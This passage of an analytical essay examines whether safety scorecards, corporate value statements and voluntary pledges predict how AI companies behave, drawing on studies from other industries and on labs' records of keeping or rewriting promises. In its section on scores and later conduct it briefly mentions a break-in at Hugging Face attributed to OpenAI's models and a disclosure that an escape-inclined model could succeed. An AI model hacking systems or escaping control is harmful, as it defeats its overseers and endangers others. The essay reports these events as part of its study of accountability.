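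Meta's record did not match its policy. The policy earned full marks for banning retaliation and for protecting people who report breaches of its safety framework. Yet Meta had obtained an emergency arbitration ruling against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook. The ruling forbade her to promote her memoir or disparage the company, and she faced a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Meta argued that she had broken a non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left. The reviewers gave Meta a D+ for governance and cited its enforcement of the agreement.

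One item in the quality rating covers whether the policy states that non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent people from reporting safety problems. Meta scored 0 on it, but the average hid this warning because the other items outweighed it. An assessor would do better to treat a few items as essential, so that good marks for reporting channels could not make up for a company's freedom to silence former staff.

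The record is also a noisy measure. Google's entry includes a sales employee who said the company had retaliated after she reported a manager for sexual boasting to clients. A judge dismissed her claims, and the case had nothing to do with AI safety. OpenAI's entry includes an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. The company later dismissed her, citing sexual discrimination, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether her opposition contributed to her dismissal.

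Large companies will also accumulate more cases than small ones. If one employee in 10,000 brought a public retaliation claim each year, a company with 100,000 staff would expect ten claims a year, while a lab with 500 would expect one every 20 years. The institute found no reported cases at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Some reviewers thought there was therefore little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of known retaliation. All three got an F for governance.

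### What else affects the score

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. If answering had nothing to do with rank, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers evidence that can earn a company credit, and taking part is one of the 37 indicators. xAI's fall fits either explanation, because it had answered the previous survey but not this one, and reviewers also had reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualized images of minors.

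Companies can draw criticism by answering candidly. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished their work on a model only after many of its own staff had started using it, and the institute recommended earlier testing. A company that skipped the question avoided that criticism. The disclosure seems to have done OpenAI little harm, since the institute still ranked it first for risk assessment. A false answer might have done even less harm, because the institute cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation.

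National norms affect what companies publish. In China, binding rules and official standards cover much of what voluntary policies cover in the United States, and the country has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers. A missing whistleblowing policy is therefore weaker evidence about culture at DeepSeek than it would be at an American lab. The institute gave reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation to help them allow for this. Reviewers could use it to judge missing documents more cautiously, but not to learn how DeepSeek's managers treat objections.

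The reviewers' own views can also affect the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several reviewers are prominent researchers and advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI. The institute says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. A strict panel would lower every company's grade without necessarily changing the order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the finding that no company deserves better than a C+.

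The institute's advocacy could affect the ranking. Companies get credit on one indicator for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it is safe. Another indicator covers their positions on AI regulation, which the institute campaigns on. The Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025*, the newsletter issue that carried the December scorecard, also criticised a White House order against state AI laws as "legally dubious". A company's opposition to a safety law may well be evidence of its priorities, but readers who think the law is bad should give that evidence less weight.

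These effects are probably small near the top of the table. Taking part in the survey and endorsing the statement are two of the ten indicators for information sharing. With equal weights, raising or lowering both by one full letter grade would change the overall score by about 0.03. That is still more than the gap in overall score between Z.ai, which answered the survey and whose chief executive signed the statement, and Alibaba Cloud, which did neither.

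Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalizes open models, because customers who download a model can add the safety controls they need. This is partly right, since one indicator covers whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards by retraining a model, and preventing this is very hard once anyone can download the model. But the institute also noted under another indicator that open models give outside researchers deep access. Mistral could also have answered the survey and published the safety framework it had promised at the Seoul summit while keeping its models open.

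Companies can also raise their scores without changing how they treat staff. The Future of Life Institute lists improvements that each company could make "with relatively modest effort", which for several companies include publicizing a whistleblower policy. Publishing a policy does some good because employees can quote its promises to a manager. But once companies publish policies for the sake of the grade, the grade becomes a less reliable measure of how they treat staff, an example of Goodhart's law.

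### Scoring culture from a document

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, did a narrower and more systematic evaluation of twelve safety frameworks. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Three criteria concern culture: what leaders state about risk, how staff handle risk in their daily work, and whether people can speak up.

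Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower on daily work. The chipmaker NVIDIA got the highest score, 75%, for a framework that describes building risk awareness into engineers' jobs, interviewing them about early warning signs and holding safety drills. Anthropic got 50% for requiring regular training in information security. xAI also got 50%, for a passage about possibly surveying employees on how they expect AI to develop. Such a survey would show little about whether employees feel pressure to skip a test.

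A researcher could assign all these scores without meeting an employee. A score of 10% means that the framework contains almost nothing about culture, but the company might hold drills every month and never mention them. Another company could score 75% for drills that never took place. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of error and argue that companies should document such practices anyway. That demand is fair if the aim is to hold companies to their word, but an assessor trying to measure culture would still have only what Schein calls espoused values, the values a company says it holds.

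The scores for speaking up depend heavily on which document the assessor reads. xAI got 75% because it promises in its framework to protect whistleblowers, yet the Future of Life Institute rated its whistleblowing policy at 1.0 out of 10. OpenAI got 25% because it mentions a whistleblowing policy in its framework but doesn't promise there that it won't retaliate. The institute gave the policy itself, which is a separate document, full marks for its provisions against retaliation.

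Anthropic and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored highest for speaking up, with 90% each. The evaluation discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. The scoring may still have been fair, because a framework drafted with advice from people who know the criteria will meet more of them. But advice on drafting doesn't make employees more willing to challenge a manager.

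### Do the scorecards agree?

Both scorecards cover five of the same companies.

| Company | Index, overall | Stelling and colleagues, overall | Index, governance | Stelling and colleagues, governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | B | 49% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | C | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | C- | 12% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | D+ | 15% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | F | 16% |

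The two scorecards' overall rankings are almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.9 (1 would be perfect agreement). The correlation is only 0.6 for governance, the domain closest to culture, and random rankings would agree at least that well about one time in six. On governance, both scorecards put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but they rank the other three companies in opposite order.

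A third scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues gave the two almost equal scores, and attribute the difference to their own focus on explicit commitments. Meta's framework sets out concrete threat scenarios, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Other scorecards also count factors such as published safety research, on which Google DeepMind does better.

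Where the scorecards agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they share sources. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also supplied evidence, although the institute's reviewers chose the grades. The institute also used AI Lab Watch's records of safety research. If SaferAI had misread a company's framework, the same mistake could have lowered the company's score on both SaferAI's and the institute's scorecards.

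### Scores and later conduct

Neither the institute nor Stelling's team tests whether its scores predict what companies do afterwards. Stelling and colleagues suggest that future work examine whether stronger commitments go with better documented practice. With only nine companies, though, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant.

Two events in 2026 allow a rough check. One is Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment in February, which one of the institute's reviewers said had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ in December to B- in July. The reviewers judged the new version the most detailed of the nine companies' frameworks, and may have been rewarding other parts of it. Even so, the higher grade could have misled a reader who wanted to know which promises a company would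 keep under commercial pressure.

The other is the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's models in July, the month the index appeared. The institute had just ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. One incident cannot discredit a ranking, but OpenAI's survey answers had been more informative than its grade. The company had written that using models with strong hacking skills internally was itself risky, and that a model inclined to escape "could plausibly succeed". The institute had also made a relevant recommendation, that OpenAI assess these risks before its staff used a model widely.

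The institute could test its grades by naming, in each edition, ten events that outsiders can check within six months. One might be whether a company publishes its safety results on the day it releases a model, normally in a document called a model card. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card in 2025, although it had committed to share its evaluation results. Nine companies and ten events would give 90 outcomes per edition. Outcomes at the same company would tend to be correlated, so they would count for fewer than 90 independent tests, but after a few editions readers could see whether companies with higher grades had behaved any better.

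## What value statements and voluntary pledges predicted in other industries

Nobody has yet tested whether AI companies with better grades go on to behave better, but business researchers have run similar tests on companies in other industries. Some compared companies' advertised values with their performance or with what their employees reported. Others compared companies that had signed a voluntary pledge with similar companies that had not. The results give a base rate for how much to trust a company's promise before looking at its own record.

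### Values on the website

In *The Value of Corporate Culture*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2013) read the websites of S&P 500 companies and found that 85% advertised a set of values and about 70% claimed integrity or something close to it. Claiming integrity had no detectable link with a company's profitability, its market value relative to its assets, or how often it faced class-action lawsuits. Companies that claimed integrity did have higher customer satisfaction, perhaps because companies write their websites with customers in mind.

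The researchers then used surveys by the Great Place to Work Institute, a consultancy that ranks employers. Their sample covered 679 companies and about 410,000 full-time employees, who rated statements such as "Management's actions match its words" from 1 to 5. Listed companies with better ratings tended to have a higher market value relative to their assets. A rating one standard deviation higher went with a relative market value 0.19 standard deviations higher.

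That figure includes a correction for the halo effect, the tendency of contented employees to rate everything highly. Guiso and colleagues adjusted for answers to a supposedly unrelated statement, "This is a physically safe place to work". When they used "I can be myself around here" instead, the estimate rose to 0.47, so it depends heavily on the correction. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because success may make employees think better of their managers.

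An earlier draft, *The Value of Corporate Values* (2011), compared advertised values with staff ratings at 197 companies. The correlation was −0.01 for safety and −0.02 for integrity. The largest correlation for any of the nine values was 0.12, for teamwork, which could be chance. Managers' ratings matched the advertised values no better than other employees' did, so the mismatch can't be explained by managers failing to pass the values on to their staff.

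The correlation for safety was close to zero, so advertising safety was uninformative. The draft suggests that companies like BP advertise safety to cover up a bad record, but the correlation would be clearly negative if most companies did this.

These companies had applied to be surveyed, many presumably hoping to appear on a published list of the best employers, so the sample probably contains few very bad ones. That makes any correlation harder to detect. Staff may also have rated their employer generously to help it onto the list.

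### What employees write in reviews

*When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?* (Sull, Turconi and Sull, 2020, in MIT Sloan Management Review) compared the official values of 444 large organizations with how employees wrote about nine common values in Glassdoor reviews. Using these reviews meant that companies did not have to volunteer. The study gave a value more weight if the company listed fewer values, so innovation counted for 25% at a company that listed four values and 5% at one that listed 19. An organization's integrity score, for example, was the share of reviews mentioning integrity that did so positively.

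All nine correlations were very weak, and four were negative. The article concludes that there is no correlation, which slightly overstates the result, because its notes report statistically significant positive correlations for agility, innovation and respect. But with 444 organizations, a correlation of about 0.1 is enough for significance, so official values would still be a very poor guide to what staff thought. Boeing had listed integrity, quality and safety among its "enduring values".

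Review sites have their own biases. Reviewers choose to write, and nobody knows how they differ from colleagues who don't. Scoring adds another bias, because people may mention integrity mainly when they think it is missing. Suppose 90% of a company's reviewers trust its managers. If 2% of those reviewers mention integrity, compared with 20% of the reviewers who distrust the managers, only 47% of the reviews that mention integrity will be favourable. A company that advertises integrity may also attract staff who judge it more strictly, which would hide a real difference in conduct.

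Employers have an interest in good reviews. MIT Sloan Management Review says on its project page that they cannot manipulate Glassdoor, citing the site's algorithms and human moderators. Glassdoor is a partner in the project, so this is not an independent assessment. Moderators may catch fake reviews, but they would have more trouble catching a genuine one that a manager had requested from his happiest employee. The publication also reports that only 10% of reviewers give one star. This is some evidence that the site is not just for angry people, but it does not show that its reviewers are typical.

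The averages in this study rest on about 1.2 million reviews, so random error was probably a minor problem for most companies, but it would be a serious one at an AI lab. If 20 reviews mention integrity and half of them are favourable, the 95% range for the score runs from 28% to 72%, even if reviewers are a random sample of staff. Reviewers may also be recruiters or salespeople who have never seen a safety test, and staff who have seen one may be bound to secrecy.

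### Responsible Care

Pledges are easier to test than values, because researchers can compare companies that signed with companies that did not. The best-known test concerns the American chemical industry. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. In 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

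Members accepted ten principles and more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution and emergency planning. The codes required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify an amount. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), followed 3,606 chemical facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Every sizeable facility had to report its toxic emissions to the government, whether or not its owner had joined the industry's self-regulation program. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

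Companies that joined were dirtier to begin with than similar companies that didn't, and they improved no faster afterwards. In the simpler analyses they improved more slowly, but that difference was not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies. The safe conclusion is that membership brought no visible benefit.

The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly 50% over the decade. But members of the programme improved no faster after it began in 1989 than before, while non-members' improvement sped up. An observer who looked only at members would have seen steady progress and might have credited the programme.

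One possible reason is that Responsible Care also put pressure on companies that had not joined, in which case comparing members with non-members understates its effect. The study also measured only emissions. Members might have become better at preventing accidents, but accidents were too rare for any improvement to show.

### Decoupling

Decoupling, the gap between policy and practice that Zohar and Polachek described in safety management, would explain such results. The gap can last because outsiders can easily check whether a company has a policy, but not what its employees do day to day.

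A company can adopt a policy only symbolically without anyone lying. A safety director may write the policy in good faith while the company goes on promoting plant managers for meeting production targets. King and Lenox, drawing on 1977 work by the sociologists Meyer and Rowan, accept that merely symbolic adoption can result from either deception or naivety.

A shared code can even make it harder for outsiders to tell careful companies from careless ones. Without one, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and some of those differences would show which were careful. Once every company has adopted the same code, they look alike. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen", and add that membership can serve as insurance, since a company can cite it after an accident to show that it followed accepted practice.

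*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes several ways such schemes can fail. Bad performers may join to improve their image (adverse selection), members may stop trying after joining (moral hazard), and companies may leave others to repair the industry's reputation (free riding). The chemical data fit adverse selection best, since members were dirtier than non-members from the start.

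### The Business Roundtable statement

In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an association of the heads of large American companies. They promised to deliver value to employees, communities and others with a stake in their companies, not only to shareholders.

In *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023) compared 141 listed signatories with 3,961 listed companies that did not sign. They weighted the non-signatories to match the signatories on characteristics such as size, growth and debt. They measured conduct mainly by penalties of more than $5,000 for breaking federal rules, most of which concerned workers or the environment.

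Signatories were 21 percentage points more likely than comparable companies to have had a penalty in a given year. About 54% of the weighted sample had one, which implies rates of roughly 65% for signatories and 44% for comparable companies. The gap did not narrow significantly between 2018 and 2020. The pandemic disrupted business in 2020, but the researchers reached the same conclusion when they compared 2017–18 with 2020–21.

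Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, studied the same statement and reached a more favourable conclusion. Signatories had better scores from a commercial agency that rates companies' social and environmental performance, and their scores for treatment of employees and communities later improved. They were also slightly more likely to end their business in Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

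The ratings are weak evidence. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that agencies rated signatories highly, but their earlier research found that these ratings reflect how much a company discloses, not how often it breaks the law. Leaving Russia is better evidence, because it could cost a company money and came at least two and a half years after the signing. It was also far more public than a fine for an unsafe warehouse. Perhaps a pledge affects conduct mainly where outsiders are watching, though one small difference doesn't establish that.

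### How a promise can bind

Dammann and Lawrence argue that signing the statement is a credible signal of intent to comply, even though signing has no immediate downside, because a chief executive who later acts against it risks public shaming and a reputation for dishonesty. Executives who never meant to comply are more likely to be caught breaching it, so they have more reason not to sign. The argument depends on outsiders noticing breaches. If they seldom do, insincere executives can sign with little risk.

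A promise can also influence people inside the company that makes it. Guiso and colleagues point out that advertising a value may attract employees who share it. Once the value becomes a norm, colleagues can shun someone who breaks it, even if no court could prove a violation. Managers who then broke their own word would risk destroying a norm they rely on to keep everyone else honest. King and Lenox describe similar hopes for Responsible Care, whose meetings were supposed to spread new values and good methods and embarrass laggards, but the emissions data show little sign that this worked.

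Some evidence suggests that talk can predict action. Raghunandan and Rajgopal cite a study by Chava, Du and Malakar, in which companies that discussed the environment on calls with investors later released fewer toxic chemicals. They suspect that this talk is more informative because companies are often answering an analyst's question, which leaves less room for self-promotion. By contrast, almost none of the chief executives who signed the Roundtable statement had asked their boards to approve it first. This suggests that the executives expected to change very little, although a board's approval would not have guaranteed that a company kept its word.

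### A scheme with a regulator behind it

The usual example of a successful scheme is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies monitor one another. According to King and Lenox, Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, judged that it greatly reduced the risk of accidents. Twice it gave its assessment of a plant to the government's nuclear regulator, which then inspected the plant and in one case ordered a shutdown.

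Responsible Care had nothing comparable. One board member of the chemical association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could in theory expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time of the study. Competition law also limited how far it could punish its members.

The nuclear industry also had fewer companies, and regulation limited the competition between them, so a careful operator was less likely to lose business to a careless one. Any of these differences could explain the better result. Rees's verdict also lacks the comparison with non-members that makes the chemical study persuasive.

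In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King concludes from research on such schemes that effective ones face pressure from campaigners or a threat of government regulation, often use third parties to check compliance, and have some way of revising their rules. By 2002, the chemical industry had moved in this direction, replacing its old codes and adding a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King credits the research with helping to bring about reform. Only a new comparison of emissions could show whether the reforms made factories cleaner.

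### From thousands of factories to a dozen labs

AI developers have much in common with the chemical companies of 1989. Jennifer Nash studied American trade associations and found that they imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considered unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. In such an industry, one company's accident harms every company's reputation, so companies have a reason to make promises together. But King and Lenox observe that an association can protect this shared reputation by changing perceptions without fixing the underlying problem.

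There are about as many frontier developers as there were nuclear companies, or fewer, and their small number should make it easier for them to watch one another. But they compete much harder than regulated utilities did, so a lab that keeps a burdensome promise can lose customers to one that breaks it. The nuclear example is therefore encouraging only for pledges that an outside body enforces.

Nobody could repeat the chemical study on AI labs, because it needed hundreds of companies, many of them outside the programme, and emissions reports that the law required from members and non-members alike. If all the leading labs sign a pledge, no comparable non-members remain. Researchers can still compare a lab's conduct before and after it signs, but in the chemical industry they would have credited the programme with progress that was already under way.

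The promises in all these studies were also vague. A company can claim integrity, or an unspecified reduction in waste, with little risk of being proved wrong. The base rate so applies most directly to statements such as "safety comes first", which should barely change a reader's opinion of a lab. A promise to finish a named test before releasing a particular model is different, because a single date can show that the lab released the model first. None of these studies measured how often companies keep promises that specific.

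## How AI companies' promises compare with what they did

Since 2023, AI companies have made many public promises about safety, some of them specific enough for an outsider to check. Broken promises are still hard to count because companies rarely announce them. A company can also rewrite a promise before it falls due and then truthfully say it did not break it.

### Rules for judging a promise

An assessor should start from the exact words the company first published, because web pages change. From these, the assessor can tell whether the company promised an action or only an aim, whether it set a date, and whether outsiders could see the result. For example, anyone can check online whether a company published a safety framework by the month it promised, whereas a promise to protect children has no date or agreed test.

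Many safety promises are conditional, such as a pledge to pause training if a model becomes too dangerous for the company's safeguards. Until a model reaches that point, the company has neither kept the pledge nor broken it.

An assessor can record each promise as kept, broken, rewritten before it fell due, or unverifiable. Rewritten promises need their own category because they can greatly change a company's score. Suppose a lab makes ten promises, keeps six, breaks one and rewrites three just before they would have become hard to keep. The lab can say it kept six of the seven that fell due, or 86%, but anyone who relied on the original ten saw only 60% of them kept.

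A company is sometimes right to rewrite a promise, since new evidence can show that the promise was pointless or even harmful. The assessor should also record the company's reason and how soon the promise was due when the company changed it.

### The White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed up in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, labelling AI-generated images, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies. They agreed on 363 of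 the 480 scores (76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, and the published paper gives an average of 54%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which must be a slip. With 11 zeros and no full marks, it could not exceed 21%.)

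These scores measure what companies disclosed about themselves by 31 December 2024. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis so that every company controlled its own score. A company could get a point for an unverified claim but got zero if it said nothing. Some of the zeros for weight security may therefore belong to companies that had good defences but preferred not to describe them, and others to companies that mostly don't build models.

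Other points were easy to earn. All 16 companies got one for having a forum for sharing information, because they had joined a consortium run by the US government's AI safety institute. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether members shared information about risks there. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, earned 11 points in total, four of them for labelling AI-generated audio and images, apparently because it made no models that produce either. Companies did not lose points for contradictory conduct. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

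A company can therefore score highly even if its practice is weak. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, gives the example of bug bounties, rewards for outsiders who report flaws. OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models, and Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, who assessed companies for AI Lab Watch, thought the promise was worded so vaguely that even a programme with many such exclusions arguably complied.

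The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, because it has no scores from before the companies signed. Those that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. In the chemical industry, by contrast, the companies that joined Responsible Care had been dirtier than the rest. Simply comparing signatories with other companies would therefore be misleading in both cases.

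### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. It promised this effort 20% of the computing power it had at the time. Few AI companies have put such a clear number in a safety promise.

OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after forming it, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. About six people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never received the 20% it was promised and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly refused its requests for chips. A later New Yorker investigation put its share at 1–2%, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

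The promised amount was unclear because OpenAI had not said how quickly it would hand over the computing power. One source, whom Quartz quotes from Fortune's report, did not know whether to expect 20% or 5% a year for four years. The promise also referred to the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, while its total was growing. If the total had doubled by the following year, the team should have had 10% of the new total on the first reading and 2.5% on the second. A share of 1–2% would be well below the first figure and slightly below the second.

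OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Since it had promised the computing power to an effort and not just to a team, it could argue that later safety work elsewhere in the company counts. Without published figures, outsiders can't check how much computing power that work received. The best conclusion from the accounts of numerous anonymous insiders is that OpenAI broke the promise while the team existed. A quarterly statement of the chip hours that safety researchers had requested and received would have shown whether OpenAI kept its promise.

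### Safety frameworks after Seoul

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies signed later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 of the 20 signatories as having published one by December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI had done so before the Seoul summit, so this part of the promise required nothing new of them. In July 2026, 17 months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute found that two signatories, Mistral and Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu AI), still had no framework.

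Most signatories kept their promise to publish a safety framework, which was easy to check because the documents were on public websites. The promise probably had some effect, because far more companies have frameworks now than before the summit. But new laws in California and Europe also encouraged companies to publish, so the increase isn't due to the promise alone.

The contents of the frameworks vary widely. METR found that nine of the twelve set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine described conditions for halting a release, and eight described conditions for halting development. A company could publish its framework on time without making clear what would lead it to halt a release or development.

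### Reports that should accompany a model

The White House signatories also promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests. All 16 reported capabilities, which is unsurprising because doing so helps sell the product. Safety reports are a better test of whether companies keep their promises, but a report published after a model's release comes too late to help anyone who wanted to object to the release.

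In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safety policies. According to The Decoder, it still planned to publish its safety reports with each new model. That same week it released GPT-4.1 without one, as Particle.news' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions* notes. OpenAI could argue that GPT-4.1 was exempt because its promise covered frontier models, but a company that decides for itself which models count as frontier can use that argument to excuse almost any missing report.

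Other companies have similar gaps. Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after making the model available in March 2025. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (see the section on scorecards). These few well-known cases don't show how often safety reports are late or missing. To measure that, a researcher could list every major release since 2023 and count the days until its safety report appeared. This would be worth doing because companies release models often, while most of their other promises fall due only once.

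### Bans on military use

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used to prohibit military uses of their AI. According to the Future of Life Institute, all four gradually reversed these bans between 2024 and 2026 and began seeking defence work.

The reversals are more fairly described as policy changes than as broken promises. A usage policy sets out what customers may do now, and most readers know that a company can change it. The original bans were also clear, and anyone could see when they were removed. But employees who had joined a company partly because of its ban could reasonably feel that it had broken a promise to them.

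Anthropic did keep two narrower limits, on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of the company's model, and Anthropic lost the contract because it refused. Few other promises in this section have been kept at such expense.

It is nevertheless hard to check whether customers keep to these limits. Interviewers asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had made the final decision. If the company doesn't know how a customer used its model, outsiders have little chance of checking whether the customer kept to the limits.

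### What became of Anthropic's first policy

Pledges to pause matter most for safety culture, because a lab that pauses loses time to its competitors. Anthropic made the best-known one in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the first safety framework from any AI company. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 covered models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to act on their own. Anthropic planned to define ASL-4 and above later.

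Anthropic kept its promise to introduce ASL-3 safeguards. In May 2025 it activated them for the relevant models as a precaution, because its tests could not show whether the models had crossed the threshold. The safeguards included classifiers, separate systems that block requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons.

Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he believes Anthropic would not have achieved as much protection against jailbreaks without something like it. The work required many teams with other priorities, and staff had to handle complaints from customers when the classifiers blocked harmless requests. The policy gave everyone the same goal, and a designated officer met the teams regularly to pursue it. Karnofsky is unsure that the result was worth all the effort. He has an interest in defending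 the policy, but his account is detailed and includes criticism.

Anthropic made the security half of ASL-3 easier in the same month, shortly before meeting it. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it covered, and the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders. The company argued, perhaps correctly, that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by large numbers of users was the greater danger. Karnofsky says some people had believed the company was aiming to stop even skilled employees with authorized access from stealing the weights, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time available.

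Anthropic dropped another promise altogether, which was to define its tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model (Anthropic, 2023). It withdrew this commitment in March 2025, two months before it activated ASL-3, saying that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. The models that needed ASL-3 safeguards in May may already have been in training in March. If so, the deadline for defining the tests had passed before Anthropic withdrew the promise, but only the company's training records could confirm this.

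### From "commit to pause" to "cannot commit"

Anthropic's 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy* stated that the company would "commit to pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for their level. The May 2025 version still described the whole policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The more demanding measures are now recommendations, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

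Defenders of the change point out that the old pledge always had exceptions. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces them through earlier versions of the policy. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it broadened the exception to cover any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

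Anthropic had nevertheless encouraged people to take the pledge seriously. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, it said it was adopting the policy unilaterally and called the pledge "perhaps the most notable aspect". Anthropic had already addressed the argument about rivals in a footnote to the 2023 policy, writing that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

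The pledge had not clearly required Anthropic to act by February 2026, so it belongs among the rewritten promises. But Karnofsky reports that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to meet the matching security standard in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or doing something with a similar effect. Anthropic therefore withdrew the pledge when it was likely to become hard to keep, which is when a promise to pause would have been most useful to everyone else.

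### Testing Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason is that pausing alone could make the world less safe if less careful companies carried on and took the lead. This argument is sound but incomplete. A developer that stops for two years while three others continue will probably have little influence over the most dangerous models.

But this danger was foreseeable in 2023, as Anthropic's footnote shows, and the company acknowledged in version 3 that the danger had not yet arisen. The broader exception of October 2024 already allowed Anthropic to continue if a reckless rival overtook it. Williams and Freund reply that using the exception would have given the company a reason to argue that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot. They think openly dropping a promise is better than keeping one the company would not follow.

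OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 and more of it in September, as the section on costly choices described, and remained a leading developer. A developer can evidently pause for a week or two without losing its position. Anthropic was worried about pauses that might last years, which nobody has tried, so it could have kept a pledge to make short ones.

The second reason, for which there is good evidence, is that thresholds proved hard to measure. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these results don't show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

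Still, uncertainty alone did not make the old policy unworkable. With ASL-3, Anthropic had assumed the worst and added the safeguards, which it could do because they were a fairly small burden. At the next level, assuming the worst might have meant stopping, so the burden of the precautions was at least as much of a problem as the difficulty of measurement.

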